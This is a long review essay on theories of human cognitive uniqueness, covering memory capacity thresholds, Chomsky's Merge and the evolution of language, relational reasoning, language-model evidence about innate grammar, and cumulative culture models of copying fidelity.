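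Humans, too, can therefore seem bad at remembering order when they do not realise that it matters. Reindl and colleagues argue that people, unlike animals, come to such tasks with years of practice in counting, music and other activities that depend on order. The same worry applies to the children's results in oddity learning.

The animal results are much less informative. No monkey reached the main test, and no chimpanzee passed within the planned 300 trials, though one passed after 324. In an earlier experiment with arbitrary sequences, bonobos had not succeeded after 2,400 trials. The difference is suggestive, but it compares one unusually successful chimpanzee with another species on another task. No chimpanzee finished the test in the condition without the physical connection, so the experiment cannot show whether that connection helped them.

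Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite conclusion in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*. They think humans have a special ability to represent the order of events, and point out that the apes and monkeys struggled again. On their account, other animals store each event as a memory trace that fades. After A and then B, an animal has a fresh trace of B and a weaker one of A. It should easily tell AB from A alone, find AB and BA harder to tell apart, and have the most trouble with AB and B, which both leave a fresh trace of B. For a mind that stores the order itself, the three comparisons should be about equally easy. Comparing errors across these pairs is a better test than counting trials, which only measures how long an animal takes to learn.

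If Lind and colleagues are right, much of what looks like general capacity is a more specific advantage. There is some evidence on each side. *Can monkeys and apes use sequence order to resolve perceptual ambiguity?* reports no sign that two macaques and Kanzi, a bonobo trained in the use of symbols, used order to interpret an ambiguous stimulus. But *Model based animal cognition slips through the sequence bottleneck* (2025) disputes a related claim, that poor memory for order prevents animals from simulating events in their minds, and cites evidence of such simulation in mammals and birds. Oddity learning also favours the general theory, since it requires no memory for order, yet children are much faster at it than chimpanzees.

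### One more item of memory

In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon summarised how more of the same capacity could produce something new: "differences in degree lead to differences in the kind". The paper's simplest example is the sequence ABAB. To see that AB occurs twice, a learner has to hold four items in mind. A learner that can hold only three sees ABA, which might be a mirror image or the start of no pattern. With room for one more item, it could learn a new class of rules.

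Cantlon and Piantadosi made the idea more precise with a computer model that looks for the shortest program that generates a sequence. For "abbabbabb", a program can build "abb" and repeat it three times. If no program is shorter than the sequence itself, even an ideal learner might as well memorise it. They found that very short sequences generally have no shorter program, and that useful rules begin to appear once the learner can use more than four or five items.

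A simplified calculation shows where such a threshold comes from. Suppose that remembering an item costs one unit, and that expressing "repeat this so many times" costs $c$ units. Memorising $k$ copies of a pattern of $u$ items costs $uk$, while the rule costs $u + c$. The rule is cheaper when

$$u(k-1) > c.$$

For ABAB, $u$ and $k$ are both 2, so the left side is 2. If $c$ is 1, four items are enough. If $c$ is 2, the learner has to see AB a third time, for a total of six items. So there is a threshold, but its position depends on how easily the mind can express repetition, which is a feature of its architecture.

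ABAB is also not the best example, because a learner that watches a longer run can master it in other ways. With memory for one item, it can learn that B follows A and A follows B. With memory for three, it can learn that each item matches the one two places earlier, a rule that carries over to CDCD. ABBA is a more convincing example because its first and last items match, and a learner that can hold only three items at a time can never compare them.

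Even so, a four-item threshold does not separate humans from other primates, because baboons recall four locations better than chance and trained chimpanzees remember five numerals. Cantlon and Piantadosi could answer that holding four items is easier than holding them while also working out how they are related. That is plausible, but then the capacity that matters is something other than memory span, and they need another way to measure it.

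Child development is some evidence for a link between capacity and new abilities. Between the ages of three and five, children start to pass tests that require them to understand that someone else has a false belief. Their ability to handle several relations at once, measured on tasks that have nothing to do with other minds, accounts for 80% of the age-related variation in their scores. But many things improve between those ages, so this correlation does not prove that capacity causes the change.

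### The memory theorem

The paper's most striking argument comes from theoretical computer science. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads a string of symbols and uses a tape as memory. A language is a set of strings, and a machine recognises it by accepting those strings and rejecting all others. The language is regular if a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise it, however long the strings become. For example, AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on form a regular language, because the machine only has to keep track of which letter comes next.

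Strings with some number of As followed by the same number of Bs do not form a regular language. Suppose a machine with $s$ states reads each run of As from length 1 to length $s + 1$. There are more runs than states, so two of them, with lengths $i$ and $j$, must leave it in the same state. The machine then behaves the same way after either run, so if it accepts $i$ As followed by $i$ Bs, it also wrongly accepts $j$ As followed by $i$ Bs. To avoid this, it needs a counter that grows with the string. Counting to $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ binary digits, or 20 for a million As.

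Petersen (2019), in *Some Remarks on Real-Time Turing Machines*, traces the theorem to a 1965 paper by Stearns, Hartmanis and Lewis. If a machine's memory grows more slowly than $\log \log n$, where $n$ is the length of the input, it can recognise only regular languages. For an input of a million symbols, $\log_2 \log_2 n$ is only about 4.3. Pighizzini (2015), in *One-Tape Turing Machine Variants and Language Recognition*, explains that this bound applies to machines that can reread the input. A machine that reads the input only once, which is closer to how people hear speech, needs memory that grows at least as fast as $\log n$ to recognise any non-regular language.

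Cantlon and Piantadosi conclude that a small increase in memory can produce a qualitatively different ability. Human languages seem to need grammars more complex than regular ones, so a species with too little memory could not process them. However, Cantlon and Piantadosi's ABAB example does not illustrate this threshold, because a regular grammar can generate repetitions of AB.

### Why the theorem does not carry over to brains

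The theorem compares rates of growth, but a brain's memory does not grow when a sentence gets longer. Any machine with a fixed memory recognises only regular languages, whether it holds ten bits or ten trillion. By this strict standard, human and chimpanzee brains are in the same class, and doubling the capacity of either would not change that.

Adding memory to a fixed machine has a more gradual effect. A counter with $b$ binary digits can count to $2^b - 1$, so each additional digit roughly doubles the longest string of As and Bs that the machine can check. People also run into limits of this kind. Cantlon and Piantadosi give the example "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which is grammatical but hard for most people to follow.

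One might still say that a person has learned an unlimited rule but runs out of memory when applying it. He and Wu (2026) give this idea a mathematical form in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*. Their model stores each symbol under the current positions of several rings, each of which counts to a fixed number and then starts again. Rings with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 positions need 28 units in total but return to the same combination only after 2,310 steps. They prove that the model behaves exactly like one with unlimited memory as long as it never has to look back further than that. Adding a ring with 13 positions would extend the range to 30,030 steps.

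This is a large gain from 13 extra units, but the rule is the same before and after. In one experiment, the machine learned to reverse strings of at most five symbols and then, with larger rings, reversed a string of a million without error. He and Wu attribute this to its design. The machine checks whether two ring positions match but has no access to the positions themselves, so a long string involves only kinds of situation it has already encountered. Other common types of neural network, trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, fail on longer ones. In this model, the architecture determines whether a learner has a general rule, and more memory lets it apply the rule to longer inputs. The model shows that a change in range need not be a change in kind, though its match to real brain circuits is a hypothesis.

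Research on animals also raises a difficulty for the theory. *Baboons (Papio papio) Process a Context-Free but Not a Context-Sensitive Grammar* reports that baboons can handle a type of grammar beyond the regular class. If so, the first boundary in the theorem does not separate humans from monkeys. Cantlon and Piantadosi think such experiments are difficult to interpret, because an animal can often handle a short list of test strings with a simpler trick.

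They also cite a broader result, that computers with more memory relative to their input can solve more problems, while a second tape adds nothing to what a Turing machine can compute given unlimited time. This seems to favour scale over architecture, but He and Wu point out that every extra tape does add power when the machine has to keep pace with its input. A listener in a conversation has to keep pace in much the same way.

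The theorem applies better to a person with writing materials, since paper lets memory grow with the problem. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe writing as a way to store capacity outside the head. But writing is a recent cultural invention, so a jump that depends on it cannot explain what set humans apart before writing existed.

### Measuring capacity

The theory needs a measure of capacity that is independent of the abilities capacity is meant to explain. Cantlon and Piantadosi discuss several, including how quickly someone responds to a choice, how well they predict the next symbol in a sequence, and how fast they learn. All of these depend on the task, and species differ in motivation and in how they trade speed for accuracy. People also compress information by grouping it or putting it into words, so measured capacity may partly reflect language. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that capacity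 may differ between social and physical problems. If it differs a great deal, it is hard to see how it could be a single, global quantity.

Using neuron counts as a substitute does not solve the problem. *Scaling the human niche* (2025) assumes that a brain's total number of neurons is proportional to its information bandwidth, and that its number of cortical neurons is proportional to its cognitive capacity. The straight-line relationship it then presents between capacity and bandwidth in mammals is therefore a relationship between two neuron counts. By the first assumption, an elephant would have three times the bandwidth of a human, because it has three times as many neurons.

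A general gap doesn't rule out a change in wiring either. *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought* (2025) uses 17 simulations to compare artificial minds with and without the ability to represent relations between several things, such as "the dog chases the cat", and to match one set of relations to another. A mind without the wiring for this might fail at analogies however many items it could remember.

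A good test would measure an individual's capacity on one set of tasks and use it to predict which rules that individual can learn on another. Cantlon and Piantadosi propose work along these lines with animals, children and machines. They see a parallel with AI, where some abilities have appeared only in very large models. The most damaging result for their theory would be finding an ape that, after equal practice, matched a child on every simple measure of memory and learning but still could not learn the rules the child learned.

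## Language as the decisive difference

The linguist Noam Chomsky argues that humans have one ability that other animals lack entirely, which is to combine words into larger units without limit. He would therefore expect that an ape with a child's memory still could not learn a child's grammar. If he is right, a small change in the brain's design explains much of the gap between human and ape intelligence, and the tripling in brain size matters less.

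Language is an attractive candidate for the decisive difference because so much else depends on it. A person can describe a law or a machine that doesn't exist yet, and others can understand the description the first time they hear it. Some monkeys have calls for particular predators, but they have few of them, rarely if ever invent new ones, and use them only for what is happening at the moment.

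### From recursion to Merge

Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch (2002), in *The Faculty of Language*, separated language in a broad sense from language in a narrow sense. The broad sense includes hearing, control of the voice or hands, and concepts, most of which they thought humans share with other animals. The narrow sense covers only the computation that builds sentences. They tentatively suggested that only this computation is unique to humans and that its core is recursion, in which a rule applies to its own results. For example, a speaker can put "Mary thinks that" in front of any sentence, so there is no longest sentence.

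Hauser and colleagues drew some of their evidence from counting. Chimpanzees have learned the numerals up to nine, but they needed thousands of trials, and each new numeral took them as long as the one before. Children learn the first three or four number words and then, at about three and a half, suddenly grasp how the rest of the list works. Hauser and colleagues admit that the comparison is not quite fair, because children usually memorise the list of number words before they know what the words mean, whereas the apes learned the meanings one by one.

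Recursion has turned out to be a poor way to distinguish humans from other animals. Jackendoff and Pinker (2005) argued that it also occurs in vision, so it cannot be the only development that gave humans language. Cantlon and Piantadosi add that some human languages do not put sentences inside other sentences.

Chomsky's more basic proposal avoids the second problem. Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues (2014), in *How Could Language Have Evolved?*, a paper he co-wrote, describe an operation called Merge. It takes two items, $a$ and $b$, and forms the set $\{a, b\}$, which can itself go into another set. To build "boys ate the apples":

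1. Merge "the" and "apples" to get {the, apples}.
2. Merge "ate" with the result to get {ate, {the, apples}}.
3. Merge "boys" with that to get {boys, {ate, {the, apples}}}.

The sets record which words belong together but not their order, which the speaker has to settle when saying the sentence aloud. Even short lists of words allow a great many groupings. With $n$ different words, each used once, the number is

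$$1 \times 3 \times 5 \times \cdots \times (2n-3),$$

which is 15 for four words and more than 34 million for ten, though nearly all of these would be nonsense.

Merge also accounts for how one word can play two roles in a sentence. In "Guess what boys eat", the word "what" introduces a question, but it also stands for the thing eaten, which would normally come after the verb. Merge can produce this by combining {boys, {eat, what}} with its own part "what", giving {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}. Speakers normally pronounce only the first "what".

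A review in Inference (2017) argues that the term "Merge" conceals layers of complexity, so the theory may be less simple than its elegant reliance on one operation suggests. The review adds that linguists could list other features specific to language that do not seem to reduce to Merge. Such features would also bear on how language evolved. Pinker and Jackendoff (2005) point out that a language faculty with many special features would suggest a long history of natural selection, while a minor extension of older abilities could have come from a chance mutation.

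### The argument for a sudden origin

Chomsky and his colleagues think that Merge appeared recently and in one step. They give three main reasons:

- A child from any population can learn any language. The ability therefore seems not to have changed since human populations separated.
- The earliest undisputed symbolic objects are shell beads from about 100,000 years ago and engraved plaques from about 80,000 years ago. Anatomically modern humans had already existed for 100,000 years or so.
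- Merge has no halfway version. Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick write in their book *Why Only Us* (2016) that "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield".

The dates are a problem for the view that language was decisive. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* puts the origin of the language faculty at 70,000 to 100,000 years ago. But in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 genetic studies and concluded that the first lasting split between human populations happened about 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000. Descendants of both branches have full language, so the capacity was presumably there before the split. The palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall is an author of both papers. The later one still treats language as the trigger for modern behaviour, but with a delay of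 some 35,000 years between the capacity and its effects. The capacity could also be far older, since the split gives only its latest plausible date.

Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, object mainly to the third reason. An operation that is simple to define may need complicated brain machinery, which many genetic changes may have helped produce. Half-bipedalism is hard to imagine too, they say, but nobody concludes that one mutation made humans walk upright. They also suggest that Merge might have arisen in stages, with the version that joins two separate items perhaps coming before the version that joins a phrase to one of its own parts.

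Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, reply that both versions are Merge with an extra condition, so the proposed stages are more complicated than the Merge they are supposed to lead to. This is a fair answer to the two-stage proposal. But they accept that many steps came before Merge, and that the simplicity of an operation does not in general reveal how many evolutionary steps it took. "One step" therefore describes the operation, and we can infer little from it about the underlying biology.

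A single mutation is also unlikely on statistical grounds. de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, granted Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions and worked out what would follow. Suppose that people with a new mutation have $1 + s$ times as many offspring as everyone else. In a population of several thousand, unless $s$ is tiny, the chance that the mutation spreads from one person to everybody is roughly

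$$P = 1 - e^{-2s/(2+s)}.$$

A mutation that doubles the number of offspring ($s = 1$) has a 49% chance of spreading, while one that adds 1% has a chance of about 1%. But very beneficial mutations arise much less often than slightly beneficial ones, and in the model their rarity outweighs their better chance of spreading. The most likely history is a medium number of mutations with medium effects. A single mutation is still possible, though less likely, but this result weakens the argument that the period was so short that there was time for only one.

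DNA from living people also points to an older and more gradual origin for language. In *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026) studied stretches of DNA that changed unusually fast after the human line split from the chimpanzee's but before it split from the Neanderthals' about 600,000 years ago. These stretches make up less than 0.1% of the genome, but genetic variants in them accounted for about 4% of the differences in how well 350 children repeated spoken sentences, slightly more than variants from the rest of the genome did. The variants in these stretches had no detectable link with nonverbal intelligence. Larger samples gave similar results, although the effects were modest.

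The result fits better with many small changes, a good part of them shared with Neanderthals, than with one recent mutation. But 4% is not much, and differences between people who all have language cannot show when Merge arose.

Language would be just as distinctive if it had evolved gradually. Hauser and colleagues note that two living species can differ in kind even if the difference between them evolved in small steps. The intermediate species are extinct, so the difference looks abrupt today however it arose.

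### Reasoning about relations

Some psychologists agree that there is a break between humans and other animals but think language is only part of it. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, call their theory relational reinterpretation. Many animals can perceive relations, such as a likeness between two things, but Penn and his colleagues think only humans can reinterpret them in terms of abstract roles that quite different things can fill, as a nest and a doghouse both fill the role of a home. They think the same ability lets people reason about causes nobody can see, such as gravity or another person's beliefs.

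Yet animals pass tests that seem to require this ability. In one test, an animal shown a pair of identical objects, AA, should choose BB over CD, and one shown EF should choose GH over JJ. Several kinds of ape have passed, and baboons and pigeons have passed versions with larger sets of objects. Penn and colleagues argue that an animal could pass without any concept of sameness, by choosing the display that looks about as varied as the one it was shown.

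Entropy is a standard measure of variety. A display of $n$ icons has an entropy of $\log_2 n$ bits if the icons are all different and zero if they are all alike. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 bits, but two have only 1 bit, which is much harder to tell from zero.

In one experiment, two baboons and two people learned the task with sixteen icons, and the researchers then reduced the sample to two icons. The people did about as well as before. The baboons still got the "same" trials right but fell to chance on the "different" ones, as expected if they were judging how varied the icons were. This is good evidence about how those two baboons solved the task, but it doesn't show that no animal could solve it another way. Penn and colleagues' claim that there is "compelling evidence of an absence" goes further than such experiments can support.

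Several replies question whether the ability is innate. *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (2008) suggests that animals might reason better about relations if they had the experiences that lead up to such reasoning in children, though nobody yet knows what those experiences are. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, asks whether external systems of symbols produce the difference. Gentner and Christie (2008) think that people are born with some relational ability but that this ability and language strengthen each other. Making analogies helps a child learn words, which then make relations easier to notice.

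Some chimpanzees did better at relational tasks once they had tokens for "same" and "different", which supports this last view. Penn and colleagues can reply that the tokens only gave the animals a way to bypass the problem. But if symbols contribute to relational reasoning, then some of the apparent difference in brain design is a difference in what brains have learned.

### A tool of thought or a channel for knowledge

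Language might have made humans powerful by improving each person's thinking. Someone with Merge could, even alone, build complex ideas and draw conclusions from them. Or language might mainly have let people learn what others had already found out, without making anyone a better reasoner. Laland and Seed cite computer models in which sharing knowledge makes individuals far more efficient at searching a large range of possibilities.

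Chomsky holds the first view, and Bolhuis and colleagues say that communication is "largely irrelevant" to what language is. The choice between the two views also affects the theory that language originated suddenly. A new ability to think would have been useful at once, but the first person with a new ability to communicate would have had nobody to talk to. De Boer and colleagues find that a mutation of this second kind has a much lower chance of spreading.

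Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argue for the second view in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), based partly on brain imaging. A network of areas, usually in the left frontal and temporal lobes, is active when people understand or produce sentences, but responds little or not at all when they do arithmetic, solve logic puzzles or think about what someone else believes.

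Their other main evidence is aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, most often from a stroke. Some people with severe aphasia can hardly produce or understand a sentence, yet they can still do sums, play chess and work out what caused what. If these kinds of thinking depended on language, they should have disappeared with it.

Defenders of Chomsky can reply that a stroke damages the system for words and sentences, while the Merge that serves thought might be elsewhere in the brain. This is consistent with his long-standing claim that speech is secondary. But it makes his theory harder to test, unless someone can detect Merge in thought without using sentences.

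A more serious reply is that people with aphasia had language for decades before they lost it, and it may have shaped their minds in lasting ways. People who never learned a language are a better test. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues, in *Number without a language model* (2011), studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a spoken or signed language and communicated with their own gestures. They held jobs and earned money, but they could not reliably match the exact number of objects in sets larger than three. So much everyday reasoning does not need language, but at least one basic tool of thought seems to come from learning it. These adults lacked a counting system, which is a cultural invention, and there is no reason to think their brains lacked Merge.

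### Apes that learn symbols and combine calls

The closest comparison of an ape and a child is Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues' *Language Comprehension in Ape and Child* (1993). It compared Kanzi, the symbol-trained bonobo, who was about eight, with Alia, a child of about two. Both had grown up with people who spoke English to them and used a keyboard of symbols. The researchers gave each 660 spoken requests, many too strange to answer correctly by guessing. Kanzi responded correctly to 72% and Alia to 66%.

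Alia and Kanzi differed much more in what they produced. During the study, the average length of Alia's utterances rose from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes (the smallest units of meaning; "dogs" has two), while Kanzi's stayed at 1.15. Pressing symbols is slower than talking, which may explain some of the difference, but it doesn't obviously explain why his utterances didn't get longer.

Kanzi also had trouble with requests that named two things joined by "and", according to Cantlon and Piantadosi. A follower of Chomsky would say Kanzi could not treat "the milk and the ball" as a single unit. Cantlon and Piantadosi think he may have lacked the capacity to keep track of all the parts. The result fits both explanations, and a better test would vary the length of a request separately from its structure.

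Wild apes combine signals without training. Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend, in *Extensive compositionality in the bonobo* (2025), used 700 recordings and over 300 features of the situations in which bonobos called to estimate what each call meant. They found four combinations whose meanings depended on the meanings of their parts. In three of these, one call seemed to modify the other instead of just adding to it. Cédric Girard-Buttoz and colleagues, in *Versatile use of chimpanzee call combinations promotes meaning expansion* (2025), found several ways in which chimpanzees in Ivory Coast change the meaning of calls by pairing them.

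These studies make it hard to argue that combining meanings began with humans. But they do not show Merge, because they concern only pairs of calls. Merge can make a pair part of a larger unit, and can make that unit part of a still larger one.

### What language models show about innate grammar

In 2002, Hauser and colleagues wrote that no known general learning mechanism could acquire a natural language from evidence alone, and that the prospects of finding one seemed "rather dim". They reasoned that any finite set of sentences fits infinitely many grammars, so a child must start with some bias towards the right kind. Chomsky calls this innate bias universal grammar.

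Language models learn by predicting the next word in a text. Nobody builds rules of grammar into them, yet they write fluent, grammatical sentences in many languages. Piantadosi argues in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023) that they have learned syntax without an innate grammar, which Chomsky's followers had considered impossible. The models do have biases, since every design makes some patterns easier to learn than others. But the same design also works for images and protein sequences, so those biases are hardly a universal grammar.

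Many linguists replied that the models learn too differently from children to settle the matter. Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz made this objection in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023). A child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion words and pieces of words, at least 3,000 times as many. With that much text, a model might learn a language without an innate grammar even if a child needs one.

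Later models have weakened this objection. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, researchers train models on at most 100 million words. The best entry in the first year scored within a few percentage points of people on a standard test of English grammar, although it went over the same text many more times than a child could. The gap in efficiency has narrowed but remains, since small models still have trouble with some rarer constructions.

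Chomsky also objects that a theory of human language should explain why people learn some kinds of language and not others. No known language, for example, forms a negative by putting a marker exactly four words after the verb. He has said that language models learn such "impossible" languages as easily as real ones, and that we therefore can't learn anything about human language from them.

Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered English text, for example by shuffling the words, reversing parts of sentences or placing markers by counting words, and trained small models from scratch on each version. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions. The difference was large for shuffled text, which has little structure left to learn, but much smaller for the counting rules, which are the more interesting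 case.

Further experiments have produced conflicting results. Xiulin Yang and colleagues, in *Anything Goes?* (2025), extended the test to a dozen languages and found that a small model usually learned the real language more easily than its impossible counterparts, though the two groups overlapped in difficulty. Imry Ziv and colleagues, in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), tested a different set of languages and alterations and found that the model usually learned the real and altered versions equally well. On present evidence, the models share at most a weak version of the human preference for possible languages.

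Chomsky's strongest claim, that no general learner could pick up grammar from examples, has therefore failed. The weaker claim, that children have some bias that helps them learn from so little, is still plausible, though the bias need not be specific to language. Neither conclusion explains where language came from, because every language model learns from sentences people have already written, and the first speakers had no sentences to learn from.

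## Accumulated culture as the decisive difference

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich, and the biologist Peter Richerson think humans differ from other apes mainly in how well they learn from one another. On this view, a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few of the skills that set humans apart. Henrich treats language as another thing people built up gradually, which made further learning easier.

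In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?*, Henrich also reverses the usual account of brain size, arguing that the human brain tripled in size because people needed to store and organise what they learned from others, such as which plants heal and how to build a house. He thinks culture changed the rest of the body too. Cooking does part of the digestion, and humans have smaller stomachs and shorter colons than expected for a primate of their size.

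Learning from others does not require understanding. When a demonstrator taps a box for no reason before raking out a reward, people copy the tap but chimpanzees do not, according to Laland and Seed. Copying steps that seem useless can help, because a traditional recipe may contain steps that matter for reasons nobody knows. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* cites a finding that people can make a wheel go faster over several "generations" of learners without coming to understand the physics.

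### One set of tests for three species

Herrmann, Call, Tomasello and colleagues (2007) tested this view, which they call the cultural intelligence hypothesis, in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. If humans specialise in learning from others, children too young for school should beat apes on social tasks but not on physical ones, whereas if humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of task.

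The team tested 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 and 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Uganda, the Republic of Congo and Indonesia. Every participant did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. Ten were physical, such as keeping track of hidden food, choosing the larger of two amounts, or telling from a noise where food was. Six were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze, or working out what a person was trying to do. These are the average percentages of correct responses:

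| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees scored about the same on the physical tasks, but children scored about twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the results strongly support the cultural intelligence hypothesis and do not support the idea of a general human advantage.

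The results are less clear-cut on individual tasks. The tie on causality depends on a single trial, in which participants had to use a stick to reach a reward. Chimpanzees succeeded 74% of the time and children only 23%. On the other three causality tasks, children averaged 80% and chimpanzees 63%. Without the three social learning trials, the social gap shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20.

Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that children's lead on most of the causality tasks allows another interpretation. Humans may be better at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be close to Penn and colleagues' view that only humans reason about unseen causes.

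A second worry is that humans ran the tests, so the children dealt with their own species and the apes did not. The team replies that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no sign that a human partner made a difference. The apes also approached new people and objects more readily than the children did, and boldness did not correlate with social scores.

The objection that the children and apes were raised differently is harder to dismiss. The children had been talking for about a year and had spent their lives with people who pointed at things and showed them how to do things. The apes had close contact with human carers, but that is not the same as growing up in a family. David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins make this objection to many comparisons of apes and children in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (2019).

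*The role of socio-communicative rearing environments in the development of social and physical cognition in apes* (2011), by Jamie Russell and colleagues, compared apes from ordinary zoos and laboratories with apes that people had raised in an environment rich in communication. The apes raised by people did better, especially on communication, and scored similarly to the two-and-a-half-year-old children Herrmann and colleagues had tested. Few such apes exist, so the result is tentative. But if rearing explains much of the social gap between apes and children, part of what Herrmann and colleagues measured was the effect of human culture on a young mind rather than an inborn talent for absorbing culture.

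The tests also measured what participants could already do, not how quickly they learned over many trials, so the tie on physical tasks does not contradict the large human advantage in oddity learning that Cantlon and Piantadosi report.

### How culture and brains could drive each other

The cultural account needs to explain why brains grew, since brain tissue uses a lot of energy and large heads make birth dangerous. Henrich and others propose a feedback loop:

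1. Some individuals work out useful things for themselves, such as how to open a nut.
2. Once there is knowledge worth copying, good copiers survive and reproduce more than others.
3. Copied knowledge outlives its inventors, and lucky errors in copying sometimes improve it, so the group's stock grows.
4. A larger stock favours brains that can hold more of it. It also provides more food, so groups get larger.
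5. Larger groups contain more people worth learning from, and a longer childhood gives more time to learn. Both make copying more valuable, which leads back to the second step.

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, a paper that Henrich co-wrote, simulated this loop. Each individual has a brain of size $b$ and an amount of useful knowledge $a$, which cannot exceed $b$. The risk of dying before reproducing is

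$$d = \frac{b^2}{10{,}000}\, e^{-\lambda a/b},$$

where $\lambda$ measures how much knowledge helps survival. If $\lambda$ is 2, an individual with a brain of size 50 has a 25% risk of dying if the brain is empty but only a 3.4% risk if it is full. A bigger brain is therefore a burden unless there is something to put in it.

In the simulation, an individual that learns alone acquires knowledge in proportion to its brain size. One that learns from another individual acquires, on average, a fraction $\tau$ of what that individual knows. Both amounts vary at random, so a learner sometimes ends up knowing more than the individual it copied. The simulation started with 50 groups of ten and ran for 200,000 generations, or five to six million years at human generation lengths.

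Most simulated species ended up learning mainly alone. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted culture as cumulative only if an individual with an average brain had less than a 0.1% chance of working out the group's average knowledge alone. When everyone began as a copier, species developed cumulative culture under a wide range of conditions once $\tau$ exceeded 0.85. When everyone began by learning alone, $\tau$ had to be close to 1, because copying is useless while nobody knows much. The ancestors also had to be fairly good at learning alone, the environment had to reward knowledge, and reproduction could not be too unequal.

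These narrow conditions would help explain why only one lineage took off, but they also make it harder to see how that lineage got started. Muthukrishna and colleagues respond that they deliberately set the rules somewhat against social learning, and that real ancestors already did some copying. The true threshold would then lie between the two cases.

The simulated species resemble real primates in some ways. Brain size correlates with group size at 0.72 among the simulated social learners, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 among primates. The match is poorer for the length of the juvenile period, which correlates with brain size at 0.17 in the model and 0.61 in primates, though the period is measured differently in each.

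Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, also found the loop plausible in simulations. It was more likely to start when some learned behaviours helped the individual and others helped the group. But other loops could have enlarged the brain. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes the main rival, in which individuals compete to outwit each other and each gain in cunning favours more cunning in everyone else. Showing that a loop would work in a simulation doesn't establish that it was the one that operated in our ancestors.

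If the cultural loop did operate, culture helped enlarge the brain, and the larger brain helped produce more culture, so brain size and culture are not competing explanations.

### How accurate copying has to be

Small improvements in copying can make knowledge last much longer. Suppose that one person invents a skill, a second copies it from the first, a third from the second, and so on, and that each copy succeeds with probability $p$. The chance that the skill reaches the $k$th copier is $p^k$. Counting the inventor, the average number of people in the chain who have the skill is

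$$1 + p + p^2 + p^3 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-p}.$$

Halving the error rate doubles the average number of steps the skill lasts. The chain lasts 10 steps on average at $p = 0.90$, 20 at 0.95, and 100 at 0.99.

This curve gets steep but has no threshold, and a single chain always breaks in the end. A threshold appears when people can learn from several others. Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, suppose that each learner tries to copy $n$ randomly chosen members of the previous generation. If a share $x$ of that generation has the skill, each attempt succeeds with probability $px$, so the share in the next generation is

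$$x' = 1 - (1 - px)^n.$$

While the skill is rare, this is about $npx$, so the skill spreads if $pn$ is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less. With two people to learn from, $p$ must exceed 0.5. At $p = 0.55$ the skill settles at about a third of the population, and at $p = 0.60$ at more than half. In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates every skill, but a small rise in $p$ can make a short-lived skill last almost indefinitely.

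Because the threshold depends on $p$ times $n$, having more people to learn from can have the same effect as copying more accurately. Accuracy can also improve without any change in the brain. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists teaching and breaking a task into simpler steps among the improvements that culture produced.

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated how skills build on one another. Each group started with two of the ten simple skills it could invent from scratch. At each step, the group invented another simple skill, combined two skills, modified one or lost one. They ran the simulation for 5,000 steps with many combinations of probabilities for these four events, using the rate of loss to represent inaccurate copying.

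The rate of loss mattered most, explaining 75% of the variation in how rich and complex a culture became on its own, compared with 30% for combination and 10% for modification. Invention from scratch made no significant difference. Culture hardly accumulated when half of all events were losses, but accumulation rose sharply when that share fell to 40%.

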